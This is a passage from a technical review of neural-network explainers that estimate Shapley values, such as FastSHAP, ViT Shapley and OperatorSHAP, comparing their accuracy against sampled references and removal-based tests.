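Fonseca and Stoyanovich tested it on 11 real data sets with two kinds of target model, a random forest and a small neural network. The table gives the correlation with exact Shapley values. For the random forest, it also includes results for a TabPFN model that received the correct attributions for 4 or 10 rows as examples.

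| Data set | Features | ExplainerPFN, neural network | ExplainerPFN, random forest | TabPFN, 4 examples | TabPFN, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 4 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Hepatitis | 4 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Contraceptive use | 5 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Heart disease | 5 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Annealing | 6 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Heart | 6 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
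| Thyroid | 6 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Abalone | 7 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| German credit | 7 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Echocardiogram | 8 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Flags | 10 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

For the random forest, ExplainerPFN was more accurate on most data sets than TabPFN given 4 examples, but TabPFN given 10 examples was more accurate on 7 of the 11. With two examples, TabPFN's correlation never exceeded 0.19 in Fonseca and Stoyanovich's results, which contradicts their statement that two examples are enough for high accuracy.

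Accuracy fell as the number of features grew (rank correlation −0.83). Even with four features, the results can be poor. For the neural network trained on the hepatitis data, the rank correlation with the exact values was −0.18, so the attributions were ordered slightly worse than random.

ExplainerPFN took between two and three seconds per 1,000 attributions, which was much faster than running SHAP on the random forest but slower than running it on the small neural network. The paper's table and text give different times for SHAP, but both support this comparison. Speed matters less here because the method is meant for people who cannot run SHAP at all.

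### Why the data cannot settle the attributions

More training data would not remove all of ExplainerPFN's error. Suppose that in the credit example, homeowners and high earners were exactly the same people. One model approves everyone with a high income, and another approves everyone who owns a home. Their predictions agree for every applicant who exists, but their Shapley values for an approved applicant differ:

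| Removal rule | Income model: income, home | Home model: income, home |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Marginal | 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Conditional | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |

Baseline and marginal removal can distinguish the two models because they run them on applicants who don't exist. An explainer that receives only the data has the same input for both models, so it must return the same answer. Under marginal removal, the answer with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the Shapley values across the models that fit the data, weighted by how likely each model is. If the two models are equally likely, that average is 0.25 for each feature, which is wrong for both models. If the income model is four times as likely as the other, the average is 0.4 for income and 0.1 for the other feature. In ExplainerPFN, the synthetic training tasks determine these weights.

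Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge that different models can make the same predictions and have different Shapley values, and that ExplainerPFN is not meant to recover those of any particular model. They describe its output as an average under the training prior, and as true to the data rather than to the model. They also concede that it estimates the relative sizes of features' attributions inaccurately, and they recommend it for triage, not as a substitute for methods that can query the model.

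The description "true to the data" fits conditional Shapley values better than it fits ExplainerPFN. Conditional values depend only on the joint distribution of inputs and predictions, so they can be determined from enough data without querying the model. But ExplainerPFN's training labels come from SHAP software, which normally uses marginal removal. If the labels were computed that way, ExplainerPFN learned to estimate values that the data may not determine.

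This also weakens the claim that no existing explainer works without model access. A masked surrogate and Olsen and Christensen's method of fitting TabPFN to each subset of features both need only the target model's predictions for complete inputs. Either could estimate conditional Shapley values from the same table that ExplainerPFN receives. Fonseca and Stoyanovich include neither in their main comparisons, which cover only methods that learn from example attributions.

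The limitation can matter a great deal to an auditor. Frye and colleagues' two census networks agreed on nearly everyone, but only one responded to a change in the recorded sex. Someone with only the inputs and predictions would have little basis for telling which network was which, and the same is true of ExplainerPFN.

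## Accuracy measured against sampled Shapley values

The most direct test of an explainer network compares its output with the Shapley values it is meant to predict. Researchers run a sampler on held-out inputs until the estimates nearly stop changing, and use these estimates as reference values. They measure how far the network's attributions are from the reference values, and how well the two correlate across the features of each input.

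FastSHAP's attributions for the census data were on average 0.023 from the references, but few readers could tell from that distance alone whether this is good. Most papers therefore also run a sampler with a growing budget and report how many model evaluations it needs to match the explainer's accuracy. This number is the explainer's sample equivalent. Sampling error shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of evaluations, so halving an explainer's error quadruples its sample equivalent. The sample equivalent is also higher when the sampler converges slowly, so an explainer can match a sampler that uses 100,000 evaluations and still be inaccurate.

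### FastSHAP on tabular data

Jethani and colleagues held out a tenth of each data set for testing and ran KernelSHAP to convergence to get reference Shapley values. The table shows how many model evaluations four samplers needed to match FastSHAP's accuracy on the census data (12 features), the news articles (60 features) and the bankruptcy data (96 features).

| Sampler | Evaluations to match FastSHAP |
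|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200–2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with paired sampling | 250–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 300–1,000 |
| Permutation sampling, each ordering followed by its reverse | 200–500 |

FastSHAP appears to replace thousands of evaluations when compared with plain KernelSHAP, but only a few hundred when compared with the best sampler, a difference of roughly four to six times. On the bankruptcy data, which has 96 features, 500 evaluations cover only about five orderings, so FastSHAP was no more accurate than an average over five orderings. The census result is also less impressive, because with 12 features, 4,096 evaluations give the exact Shapley values, and there is little need for a sampler or an explainer unless speed matters a great deal.

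In a second experiment, Jethani and colleagues tested whether FastSHAP's accuracy depends on the surrogate model. They trained explainers on the bank-marketing data, which has 17 features, using three value functions: the surrogate, marginal removal, and baseline removal with each feature's mean or most common value. In all three cases, the samplers needed at least 200 evaluations, and sometimes nearly 1,000, to match FastSHAP's accuracy. FastSHAP kept its advantage even with marginal and baseline removal, which query the target model directly, so their reference values contain no surrogate error.

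### Vision transformers

Jethani and colleagues considered reference values infeasible to compute for images, but Covert and colleagues computed them for 100 ImageNette photographs in their work on ViT Shapley. KernelSHAP with paired sampling took 30 minutes to two hours to converge on each photograph, using about 300,000 to 1.2 million evaluations.

Plain KernelSHAP needed roughly 120,000 evaluations to match the explainer's accuracy, and paired sampling reduced this to about 40,000. At the speed of the reference runs, 40,000 evaluations take about four minutes, while the explainer takes 10 milliseconds.

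The explainer's correlation with the references was just under 0.8 for the true class and just under 0.7 on average for the other classes. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36% of the variation between patches unexplained. The converged estimates also did better than the explainer in tests that remove the highest-ranked patches. The 120,000 figure in the paper's main text is not a sign of high accuracy, because with 196 patches KernelSHAP is still quite inaccurate after that many evaluations.

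Covert and colleagues trained networks on noisy labels for the same data set and tested them on 100 photographs, against reference values computed with a million KernelSHAP samples. KernelSHAP needed 10,000 to 40,000 samples to match the networks' accuracy. By squared error, it needed about 20,000 to match the network trained on 512-sample labels, or 40 times as many as went into each label. ViT Shapley's figure of 120,000 is much higher, yet the two training methods had similar errors when compared directly. The gap is probably due to the sampler, because the open-source version of KernelSHAP that Covert and colleagues used pairs subsets by default, and ViT Shapley's figure against paired sampling is also about 40,000.

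### Where sampling does better: OperatorSHAP

Stiller and colleagues compared OperatorSHAP with samplers on twelve physical data sets and at several resolutions. On the regular grids, they explained 30 test inputs at three locations each. They computed exact Shapley values as references when there were up to 16 features. With more features, they used RegressionMSR with 300,000 evaluations on all but one data set. RegressionMSR is a recent sampler that fits a model to the sampled values of $v$ and then corrects the model's errors.

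The competing methods KernelSHAP and RegressionMSR received two evaluations per feature, with a minimum of 1,024. Integrated gradients used 50 steps. The table shows the median normalized error, which is the distance from the reference divided by the reference's length. A method that returned zero for every feature would score 1.

| Data | Features | RegressionMSR | KernelSHAP | Integrated gradients | OperatorSHAP |
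|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers equation | 64 | 0.256 | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.100 |
| Burgers equation | 256 | 0.805 | 0.317 | 0.094 | 0.195 |
| Burgers equation | 1,024 | 1.357 | 28.083 | 0.317 | 0.480 |
| Shallow water | 64 | 0.416 | 0.258 | 0.731 | 0.093 |
| Shallow water | 256 | 0.575 | 0.482 | 0.455 | 0.311 |
| Shallow water | 1,024 | 0.416 | 9.197 | 0.529 | 0.527 |
| Diffusion with sorption | 64 | 0.270 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.327 |
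| Flow past a cylinder | 64 | 0.181 | 0.130 | 0.415 | 0.315 |
| Flow around an airfoil | 64 | 0.255 | 0.212 | 1.004 | 0.657 |
| Burgers equation, yes-or-no output | 64 | 0.449 | 0.535 | 1.000 | 0.160 |

With 64 features, KernelSHAP had half the explainer's error on the Burgers equation, a simple model of a fluid in which waves steepen. With 256, the explainer was more accurate. With 1,024, KernelSHAP's correlation with the reference fell to 0.05, while the explainer's was 0.90.

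That collapse is mostly due to the small sampling budget. KernelSHAP solves for 1,024 unknowns, and 2,048 subsets barely determine them, so very different attributions fit the samples almost equally well. Stiller and colleagues found the same near-singular fits with 512 subsets and 256 features, which is also two subsets per feature. Larger budgets fix the problem. With 256 features, KernelSHAP matched the explainer's score on a measure of fit with 2,048 evaluations for shallow water and 8,192 for a reaction–diffusion system, though these runs took about 950 and 3,600 times as long as the explainer. The correlation of 0.05 is therefore not good evidence of how accurate sampling usually is.

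Integrated gradients was the explainer's strongest competitor on the Burgers equation, with a lower error at all three resolutions and a correlation of 0.96 at 1,024 features. Most of these physical models are close to additive, so following a single path from the baseline to the input loses little accuracy. Integrated gradients did much worse on shallow water with 64 features, where interactions matter more. It also fails on yes-or-no outputs, as the last row of the table shows. An earlier version of the paper reported incorrect results for integrated gradients because a software bug on Apple hardware produced wrong gradients.

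OperatorSHAP was also less accurate than sampling on the irregular meshes around a cylinder and an airfoil, even though it was developed mainly for irregular grids. With 64 regions, both samplers were clearly more accurate. The explainer is much faster on these meshes, but a sampler is the better choice for someone who needs only a few explanations.

### How reference values can mislead

The sampled Shapley values used as a reference are themselves estimates. For ViT Shapley, Covert and colleagues ran KernelSHAP until its largest standard error was below a tenth of the gap between the highest and lowest attributions. This is a loose rule for 196 patches, because most of their attributions are much smaller than that gap.

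The sample equivalent can be used to check how much of the explainer's error comes from noise in the references. If a sampler matches the explainer's accuracy after $m$ evaluations and the reference uses $M$ evaluations of the same sampler, the reference's squared error is about $m/M$ times the explainer's. This ratio is at most 13% for ViT Shapley (40,000 evaluations against at least 300,000) and between 1% and 4% for the networks trained on noisy labels, so noise in the references explains little of the error in either experiment.

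OperatorSHAP's references look much less reliable at high resolution. The heat equation is linear, and for a linear model integrated gradients returns the exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP does too, once it has sampled enough subsets to determine them. On the two-dimensional heat equation with 256 features, these two very different methods had the same median error, 0.117, and almost the same quartiles. The simplest explanation is that both were nearly exact and the reference was off by about 0.117. With 1,024 features, integrated gradients had an error of 0.394 and OperatorSHAP 0.391, so the reference was probably off by nearly 0.4. If so, most of OperatorSHAP's measured error on this problem came from the reference.

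The same may be true, to a lesser extent, of the Burgers equation. Integrated gradients had an error of 0.317 there with 1,024 features. If the reference's errors are unrelated to those of the methods, the reference's own error is at most 0.317, and the explainer's true error is between about 0.36 and 0.48.

A reference can also favour the sampler that produced it. On shallow water with 1,024 features, RegressionMSR had the lowest error, but it had also produced the reference values. It did worse than both OperatorSHAP and integrated gradients on the measure of fit, which does not use the reference.

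However, that measure of fit is not a good substitute for references. Stiller and colleagues draw 10,000 subsets from the Shapley kernel, add up the attributions of the visible cells in each, and compute the $R^2$ between these sums and the actual changes in the prediction. With many features, the sums can be accurate while the individual attributions are mostly noise. On the Burgers equation with 1,024 features, RegressionMSR and OperatorSHAP had similar $R^2$ values (0.960 and 0.970), but their correlations with the reference were 0.24 and 0.90. The error bound for ViT Shapley describes the same weakness, since the loss becomes less sensitive to misattributed credit as the number of features grows.

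Averages and medians hide bad cases. For diffusion with sorption at 64 features, OperatorSHAP's median $R^2$ was 0.947, but a quarter of its explanations had an $R^2$ below 0.28, while KernelSHAP's lower quartile was 0.975. Reference sets of 100 images are also too small to provide much information about rare failures.

Reference Shapley values computed from a surrogate model cannot be used to detect the surrogate's own errors, however long the sampler runs. This limits FastSHAP's main tabular results and the ViT Shapley comparison, but not OperatorSHAP's results, which use references computed directly from the target model.

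### Exact bounds instead of samples

*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a neural network's Shapley values, which can replace some sampled references. It builds on neural network verification, a set of techniques for proving that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a region.

The algorithm bounds $v$ over each group of subsets without evaluating every subset. It then multiplies each group's bounds by the group's total weight in the Shapley formula and adds the products. If the resulting bounds are too loose, it splits a group in two according to whether some feature is present.

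In the three-feature game from the first section, feature 1 adds between 0.3 and 0.5 to every subset of the other features, so its Shapley value must be in that range. Splitting the subsets by whether they contain feature 2 gives two groups, each with half the total weight. Feature 1 always adds 0.3 in the group without feature 2 and 0.5 in the group with it, so its Shapley value is exactly 0.4. A real network's bounds are looser at first, but they become exact once the feature's contribution is linear within each group. This is easier to achieve in networks with ReLU activations because they are piecewise linear.

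Boetius and colleagues tested the method on small tabular networks with marginal removal, allowing ten minutes per input:

- Up to about 20 features, evaluating every subset was faster.
- With 25 features, plain enumeration ran out of GPU memory. The new method found exact values in a median of 316 seconds.
- With 30 features, it did not finish, but it bounded every value to within 1% of the network's output in 322 seconds.
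- With 60 features, it reached bounds of 10% on a sonar data set in 13 seconds but never got to 1%.

Bounds of 10% are of little use as references when there are 60 features, because the average feature's share of the output is less than 2%. The method failed completely on three other data sets with fewer than 60 features. One of them, Online News, is apparently the source of FastSHAP's news data.

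The method took only 34 seconds to find exact Shapley values for a convolutional network for handwritten digits, with the image divided into 64 regions and hidden regions set to zero. It was this fast because the algorithm could prove that the network's output was constant over large groups of subsets. Other networks may not have this property. On a mushroom data set, exact values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network and 670 seconds for a tanh network.

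For explainer networks, the method is most useful at roughly 20 to 30 features, where enumeration fails but exact values or tight bounds are still feasible. None of FastSHAP's four tabular data sets is in this range. Two are small enough to enumerate, the method appears to have failed on the news data, and the bankruptcy data is larger than anything in the tabular tests. A vision transformer with 196 patches and 86 million parameters is even less feasible.

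The bounds can also be used to check the samplers that produce references. Using exact values, Boetius and colleagues found that LeverageSHAP, a newer relative of KernelSHAP, was more accurate than KernelSHAP. The sample equivalents in this section would therefore be lower against current samplers. They also found that the accuracy of TreeMSR, a tree-based form of RegressionMSR, varied a lot between neural networks, which is another reason to be cautious about OperatorSHAP's references.

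### A gravitational-wave detector without reference values

Researchers who apply explainer networks don't always compare them with sampled Shapley values. In *CASPER*, Rai, Verma and Somya (2026) train a classifier to find gravitational waves in quarter-second spectrograms of detector data, and a FastSHAP-style explainer to attribute its decisions to 4,485 pixels. They instead check the explainer in two ways. Blanking the top 1% of pixels lowered the classifier's average confidence by about 0.05, and blanking the top 10% lowered it by about 0.19. For GW150914, the first gravitational wave detected, the positive attributions also followed the signal's characteristic rising pitch.

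Neither check compares the attributions with Shapley values. The second is especially weak because the signal is visible in the spectrogram, so an explainer that highlighted bright curves and ignored the classifier would pass it.

There is a specific reason to doubt that the outputs are Shapley values. Rai and colleagues hide each pixel with probability one half during training, instead of drawing subsets from the Shapley kernel. With 4,485 pixels, 95% of the resulting masks leave between 48.5% and 51.5% of the pixels visible. The Shapley formula gives subset sizes in that range only 3% of the total weight. The explainer therefore learns almost nothing about how pixels contribute when most of the spectrogram is visible or most of it is hidden. This way of sampling is closer to the one behind Banzhaf values, and the two can differ considerably when pixels interact. (The printed loss is also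 wrong. It squares only the change in the prediction, so a network could lower it forever by making its attributions more negative. The square presumably belongs around the whole difference.)

Comparing the explainer with sampled values would have been feasible on an ordinary laptop. The classifier takes 34 milliseconds per run, so evaluating one random ordering of all the pixels takes about two and a half minutes. Two independent orderings per spectrogram are enough for the unbiased error estimate described in the section on noisy labels, so 100 spectrograms would take between eight and nine hours.

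## Tests that remove the highlighted features

Reference Shapley values for images take so long to compute that most image papers test explanations indirectly. Researchers hide the patches an explanation ranks highest and measure how much the prediction changes. These tests also work for methods such as attention maps, which don't estimate Shapley values, so their distance from reference values would mean little.

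### Five common tests

Covert and colleagues used five tests to compare ViT Shapley with other methods:

- **Insertion** starts with every patch hidden and reveals them from the highest-ranked to the lowest. The score is the average probability of the explained class along the way, so higher is better.
- **Deletion** starts with the whole image and hides patches in the same order. Lower is better.
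- **Faithfulness** hides random sets of patches of every size. It correlates the drop in the prediction with the sum of the hidden patches' attributions.
- **Sensitivity-n** is the same correlation, but with exactly $n$ patches in every set.
- **ROAR** (remove and retrain) removes the highest-ranked patches from all the training and test images and trains a new classifier on what remains. A larger drop in accuracy is better.

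Insertion and deletion tests can expose an explanation that ranks irrelevant patches highly, but they use only the ranking. In the three-feature game, revealing features 1, 2 and 3 in that order takes the prediction from 0.2 to 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8. The exact Shapley values, (0.4, 0.2, 0), get the same score as (0.59, 0.01, 0) because both rank the features in that order.

There may also be no ranking that is best at every step. *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) describes two features that predict the label perfectly together but poorly alone, and a third that predicts it almost perfectly by itself. The third feature is the best single choice, but the best pair is the other two.

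Faithfulness and sensitivity-n use the attribution values themselves, but both are correlations, which stay the same if every attribution is doubled. Neither test therefore shows whether the values have the right size. For the true class, giving every patch a positive score also improves a method's faithfulness result. Sensitivity-n avoids this by keeping the number of hidden patches fixed.

ROAR retrains the classifier on images with the highlighted features removed, which avoids testing it on images unlike its training data. However, the retrained classifier is no longer the model being explained, and it can learn from the shape of the removed region.

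### FastSHAP's image scores

Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP with variants of insertion and deletion called Inclusion AUC and Exclusion AUC. They measured how often a separately trained evaluation model, given only part of an image, agreed with the target model's original prediction. The table shows results for 1,000 images from each data set. Higher inclusion and lower exclusion scores are better.

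| Method | CIFAR-10 exclusion | CIFAR-10 inclusion | ImageNette exclusion | ImageNette inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| KernelSHAP, same surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP, zero baseline | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| CXPlain | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

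(DeepSHAP is a fast Shapley approximation for neural networks, and Grad-CAM is a gradient method that does not estimate Shapley values.)

Jethani and colleagues call FastSHAP's explanations the most versatile, because no other method excels at both tests. This claim is too strong for CIFAR-10, where FastSHAP's inclusion score was no better than those of KernelSHAP with a zero baseline and DeepSHAP.

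FastSHAP and KernelSHAP estimate the same Shapley values when run on the same surrogate, but FastSHAP was clearly better at exclusion and KernelSHAP was clearly better at inclusion. The same split appeared when Jethani and colleagues scored log-odds instead of agreement. If the two tests measured accuracy, the same method should do better on both, so at least one test must be measuring something besides accuracy.

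The difference may come from how the highlighted regions are spread out. FastSHAP tends to highlight the whole object, while the KernelSHAP maps look noisy. Hiding the whole object removes most of the evidence for its class, which helps FastSHAP in the exclusion test. But neighbouring regions often look similar, so revealing a few scattered ones may make the object recognizable sooner in the inclusion test.

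These scores also don't show that an explainer can beat a converged sampler. Jethani and colleagues ran KernelSHAP with its software's default settings, which probably drew far too few samples for 196 regions. When Covert and colleagues ran KernelSHAP to convergence, it beat ViT Shapley on both insertion (0.990 compared with 0.985) and deletion (0.589 compared with 0.691, where lower is better).

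The evaluation model is another weak point. Jethani and colleagues trained it by hiding each region with probability one half, as in CASPER, so 95% of its training images had between 43% and 57% of their regions visible. Most of each inclusion and exclusion curve lies outside that range, where the evaluation model had almost no training.

### ViT Shapley's image scores

The next table gives ViT Shapley's insertion and deletion scores, the best competing score and the score of a random ranking. The X-rays come from the MURA data set. RISE scores a patch by averaging the model's predictions over random masks that leave the patch visible. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) traces the prediction backwards through the network.

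| Images and explained class | Test | ViT Shapley | Best other method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, true class | insertion | 0.985 | 0.977 (RISE) | 0.951 |
| ImageNette, true class | deletion | 0.691 | 0.779 (LRP) | 0.951 |
| Abnormal X-rays, abnormal class | insertion | 0.971 | 0.957 (RISE) | 0.849 |
| Abnormal X-rays, abnormal class | deletion | 0.307 | 0.537 (gradients) | 0.847 |
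| ImageNette, other classes | insertion | 0.093 | 0.023 (RISE) | 0.005 |
| ImageNette, other classes | deletion | 0.001 | 0.002 (RISE) | 0.005 |
| Normal X-rays, abnormal class | insertion | 0.580 | 0.406 (RISE) | 0.169 |
| Normal X-rays, abnormal class | deletion | 0.039 | 0.075 (RISE) | 0.170 |

Insertion hardly separates the methods on ImageNette's true classes, because the model soon recognizes the object even when patches are inserted at random. Deletion separates them much better. ViT Shapley's advantage is also clear for the other classes, where a method has to find, for example, the patches that make a photograph of a church look slightly like a petrol pump. Most competing methods cannot do this because they produce similar maps for every class.

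The same problem appears in the faithfulness results. For ImageNette's other classes, RISE and LRP both had correlations of about −0.68, compared with 0.67 for ViT Shapley. Hiding patches tends to raise the probability of the wrong classes, so the mostly positive scores that help these methods on the true class lower their correlations here. ViT Shapley still has room to improve, since its insertion score for the other classes was 0.093, while converged KernelSHAP reached 0.158.

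### Scoring with the surrogate used in training

These scores favour ViT Shapley because Covert and colleagues used the same surrogate for training and testing. They trained the explainer to divide up the surrogate's predictions, then tested it by measuring how those predictions changed. RISE instead computed its patch scores by setting hidden pixels to zero. If a patch matters to the surrogate but matters less when its pixels are zeroed, RISE may rank it lower than ViT Shapley does and do worse on these tests.

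In another experiment, Covert and colleagues trained a classifier with random masking from the start, so it needed no surrogate. RISE's deletion score improved from 0.860 to 0.793, while ViT Shapley's worsened from 0.691 to 0.736. ViT Shapley's lead over the best other method shrank from 0.088 to 0.057. The classifiers differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the shared surrogate accounted for only part of the lead.

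Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) show in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* that removal scores can depend strongly on the model that processes the masked inputs. They added a detector for masked reviews to a movie-review classifier and changed the classifier's output only for those reviews. They then measured comprehensiveness, the drop in confidence after removing the 10% of words ranked most important. For randomly chosen words, it rose from 0.01 to 0.65, although neither the explanations nor the accuracy on complete reviews had changed.

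A surrogate trained to return average predictions is much less likely to produce strange outputs on masked inputs. It can still have errors, though, and an explainer trained on it will reproduce them and score higher as a result when the same surrogate is used for evaluation, so a separately trained evaluator is a better check.

Covert and colleagues included one in their ROAR experiments. They removed the highest-ranked patches and measured accuracy in four ways:

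1. with the surrogate
2. with a separate evaluator trained on randomly masked images
3. with a classifier retrained on the images with those patches removed, as in the original ROAR
4. with a retrained classifier that had no positional embeddings, the signals that tell a transformer where each patch is

Accuracy fell fastest with ViT Shapley under both the surrogate and the separate evaluator, so its lead does not depend entirely on the shared surrogate. With ordinary retraining, several other methods beat it. Covert and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the removed region, because a retrained classifier can recognize a church from a church-shaped hole. When the classifier was retrained without positional embeddings, ViT Shapley again caused the fastest drop, at least when few patches were missing.

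I find this explanation convincing, partly because Covert and colleagues selected the patches for the true class. The removed region could therefore depend on the label. Attention maps are the same for every class, so removing the patches they highlight is less likely to reveal the label.

### Encoding the prediction in the choice of features

The hole in the image conveys information by accident, but a learned explainer can also encode information in its choice of features to improve its training score. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, demonstrated this with L2X, whose feature selector and predictor are trained together. On handwritten digits, L2X selected a single pixel per image, and its predictor was still right 96.0% of the time. Since one pixel is not enough to identify a digit, the selector had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer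 in the pixel's position.

ROAR can miss this, because the retrained classifier can learn the same code. Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X, which trains an evaluator on randomly masked inputs, independently of the explanations, so that it cannot learn the code. Under EVAL-X, L2X's accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing. The exact figure is unreliable because the evaluator rarely, if ever, saw inputs with only one visible pixel during training, but the conclusion hardly depends on it.

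They also proposed REAL-X, which trains the selector against a predictor that learns only from random masks. REAL-X scored 93.8% with its own predictor and 86.7% under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays, giving REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 and L2X an average of 3.57.

EVAL-X can also give a high score to an explanation that ignores how the classifier works. Hsia and colleagues took a movie-review classifier's predicted label and highlighted the words in the review most typical of that label, without using any information about how the classifier reached its prediction. With 100 words highlighted, EVAL-X's accuracy was 92.4%, almost the same as the classifier's 92.5%. EVAL-X measures whether the highlighted words predict the label. The high score is justified in the sense that these words are real evidence about the review, but the classifier may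 have relied on other words.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines an explanation as encoding if knowing which features it selected helps predict the label, even after one has seen their values. In the paper's example, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent coin flips. The label matches $a$ 90% of the time when $c=1$, and matches $b$ 90% of the time when $c=0$.

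In one example, an explanation shows only $a$ when $c=1$ and only $b$ when $c=0$. Each feature matches the label 70% of the time overall, but the selected one matches it 90% of the time. The extra accuracy comes from $c$, which the explanation never shows but encodes in its choice of feature. ROAR gives this explanation a perfect score because the remaining features contain no information about the label. Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score cannot encode. But when explanations may show only one feature, EVAL-X ranks this one above a non-encoding explanation that always shows $c$.

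### Does the objection apply to Shapley explainers?

Unlike L2X, FastSHAP and ViT Shapley prevent the explainer from passing information to the surrogate through its choice of features. They train the surrogate on random masks and keep it fixed while the explainer trains, and they also choose the subsets in the loss at random. The Shapley values therefore minimize the loss.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani and colleagues also warn about networks that output a separate linear model for each input. If the coefficients only had to predict that input's label, the network could simply encode the label in them. FastSHAP's attributions are also the coefficients of a linear model, but they must fit the surrogate's predictions on many feature subsets, which prevents this shortcut.

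However, even exact Shapley values can encode if someone keeps only the top few features. In Puli and colleagues' example, let $v$ be the probability that the label is 1, with conditional removal. When $a$, $b$ and $c$ all equal 1, their Shapley values are 0.3, 0.1 and 0. When $b$ is 0 instead, they are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2. Feature $a$ ranks first in both cases. If one explains the more likely label, $b$ ranks first by symmetry whenever $c=0$. Showing only the top feature therefore gives the same encoding explanation as above. A perfect explainer network would give it too, so the problem comes from shortening the list.

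### Label leakage

A class-specific explanation gives low scores to features that count against the class, so showing only its top features can hide the opposing evidence. *Don't be fooled* illustrates this with a hospital note in which a patient "denies chest pain". A model might predict a 55% chance of readmission from the full note, but 80% without the word "denies".

This inflates insertion scores when the explained class is the true label. The selected features can then predict the label better on average than the full input, because the method used the label to select them. Jethani and colleagues found this pattern for many class-specific methods on heart recordings, retinal photographs and discharge notes. Explaining the predicted class, as in FastSHAP's image tests, prevents this leakage on average, but it can still make the predicted class look too certain for some inputs.

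Their alternative, FastSHAP-KL, replaces the value function with the negative KL divergence between the surrogate's prediction from the whole input and its prediction from the visible features. A feature then gets credit for bringing the prediction across all classes closer to the whole-input prediction, and each input gets a single set of attributions. The table shows the average log-likelihood of the true label as features are added, with FastSHAP explaining the predicted class. Scores closer to zero are better.

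| Method | Heart recordings | Retinal photographs | Discharge notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| Sampled estimate of the same values | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| FastSHAP-KL | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| Sampled estimate of the same values | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |

FastSHAP-KL did better than FastSHAP on two of the three data sets. This doesn't make FastSHAP's attributions wrong, because the test doesn't measure class-specific values, which are needed to explain what raised the probability of one particular disease.

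The retinal results also show why a good score is weak evidence of accurate Shapley values. FastSHAP-KL scored much better than the sampled estimate of the values it was trained to predict, possibly because the sampling was imprecise. FastSHAP scored much worse than the sampled estimate of its own target values, possibly because of explainer error. The scores alone are not enough to confirm either explanation.

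## Errors on single inputs and under distribution shift

An explainer network with low average error on a test set can still be wrong on a single input, which matters to someone relying on that explanation. Drawing more samples reduces a sampler's error on that input, but an explainer network's error does not change until someone retrains the network.

In the three-feature game, the average of $m$ random orderings has an expected squared error of $0.02/m$, while an explainer that returns (0.35, 0.2, 0.02) has a squared error of 0.0029. The sampler's expected error is below the explainer's error after seven orderings and falls to 0.0002 after a hundred. The user can also compute a standard error from the spread between orderings to judge roughly how far off the sampler's estimate is, but the network's output includes no such measure.

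### Where the error on one input comes from

Part of the error comes from the explainer network's limited capacity. When the target model is a tree ensemble, its Shapley values jump as the input crosses a split. A small network tends to smooth over the jump, which makes its estimates wrong on both sides.

Inputs with few close neighbours in the training data also tend to get worse explanations. A network trained on noisy labels reduces the noise by averaging over similar inputs. If an input has $k$ close neighbours and the labels have variance $N$, the remaining squared error is roughly $N/k$. With single-ordering labels for the game above, this error would be about 0.0002 for an input with 100 close neighbours and about 0.01 for an input with two.

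Biased labels cause errors that extra training doesn't remove, because the network learns the average label. Neither extra training nor sampling from the surrogate removes surrogate error. Its effect depends on whether the errors on different subsets cancel. *Evaluating and Rewarding Teamwork Using Cooperative Game Abstractions* (2020) derives bounds for a worst case, in which an adversary places a fixed amount of error where it does the most damage, and for an average case, in which the error is spread fairly evenly.

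For images, the error in an attribution depends heavily on whether the surrogate's errors are independent across subsets. Suppose the surrogate is typically off by 0.05 on each subset of an image's 196 patches. If these errors are independent, each attribution is off by only about 0.0005, because the Shapley formula averages over so many subsets. But if the surrogate is 0.05 too high whenever one particular patch is visible and 0.05 too low whenever it is hidden, that patch's attribution is off by 0.1. Real errors probably fall in between, since a surrogate's errors on similar subsets tend to be similar.

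Finally, squared error gives little weight to inputs whose attributions are all small. Alkhatib and Boström found evidence of this in *Fast Approximation of Shapley Values with Limited Data*, using ten tabular data sets and boosted-tree classifiers. Their explainer, FF-SHAP, trains on converged KernelSHAP values and receives the target model's prediction as an extra input. It also replaces squared error with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two attribution vectors and ignores their lengths. The table gives the rank correlation with converged KernelSHAP values for seven of the data sets.

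| Data set | FastSHAP | FF-SHAP, squared error | FF-SHAP, cosine | FF-SHAP, cosine, 15% of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta Ailerons | 0.867 | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.848 |
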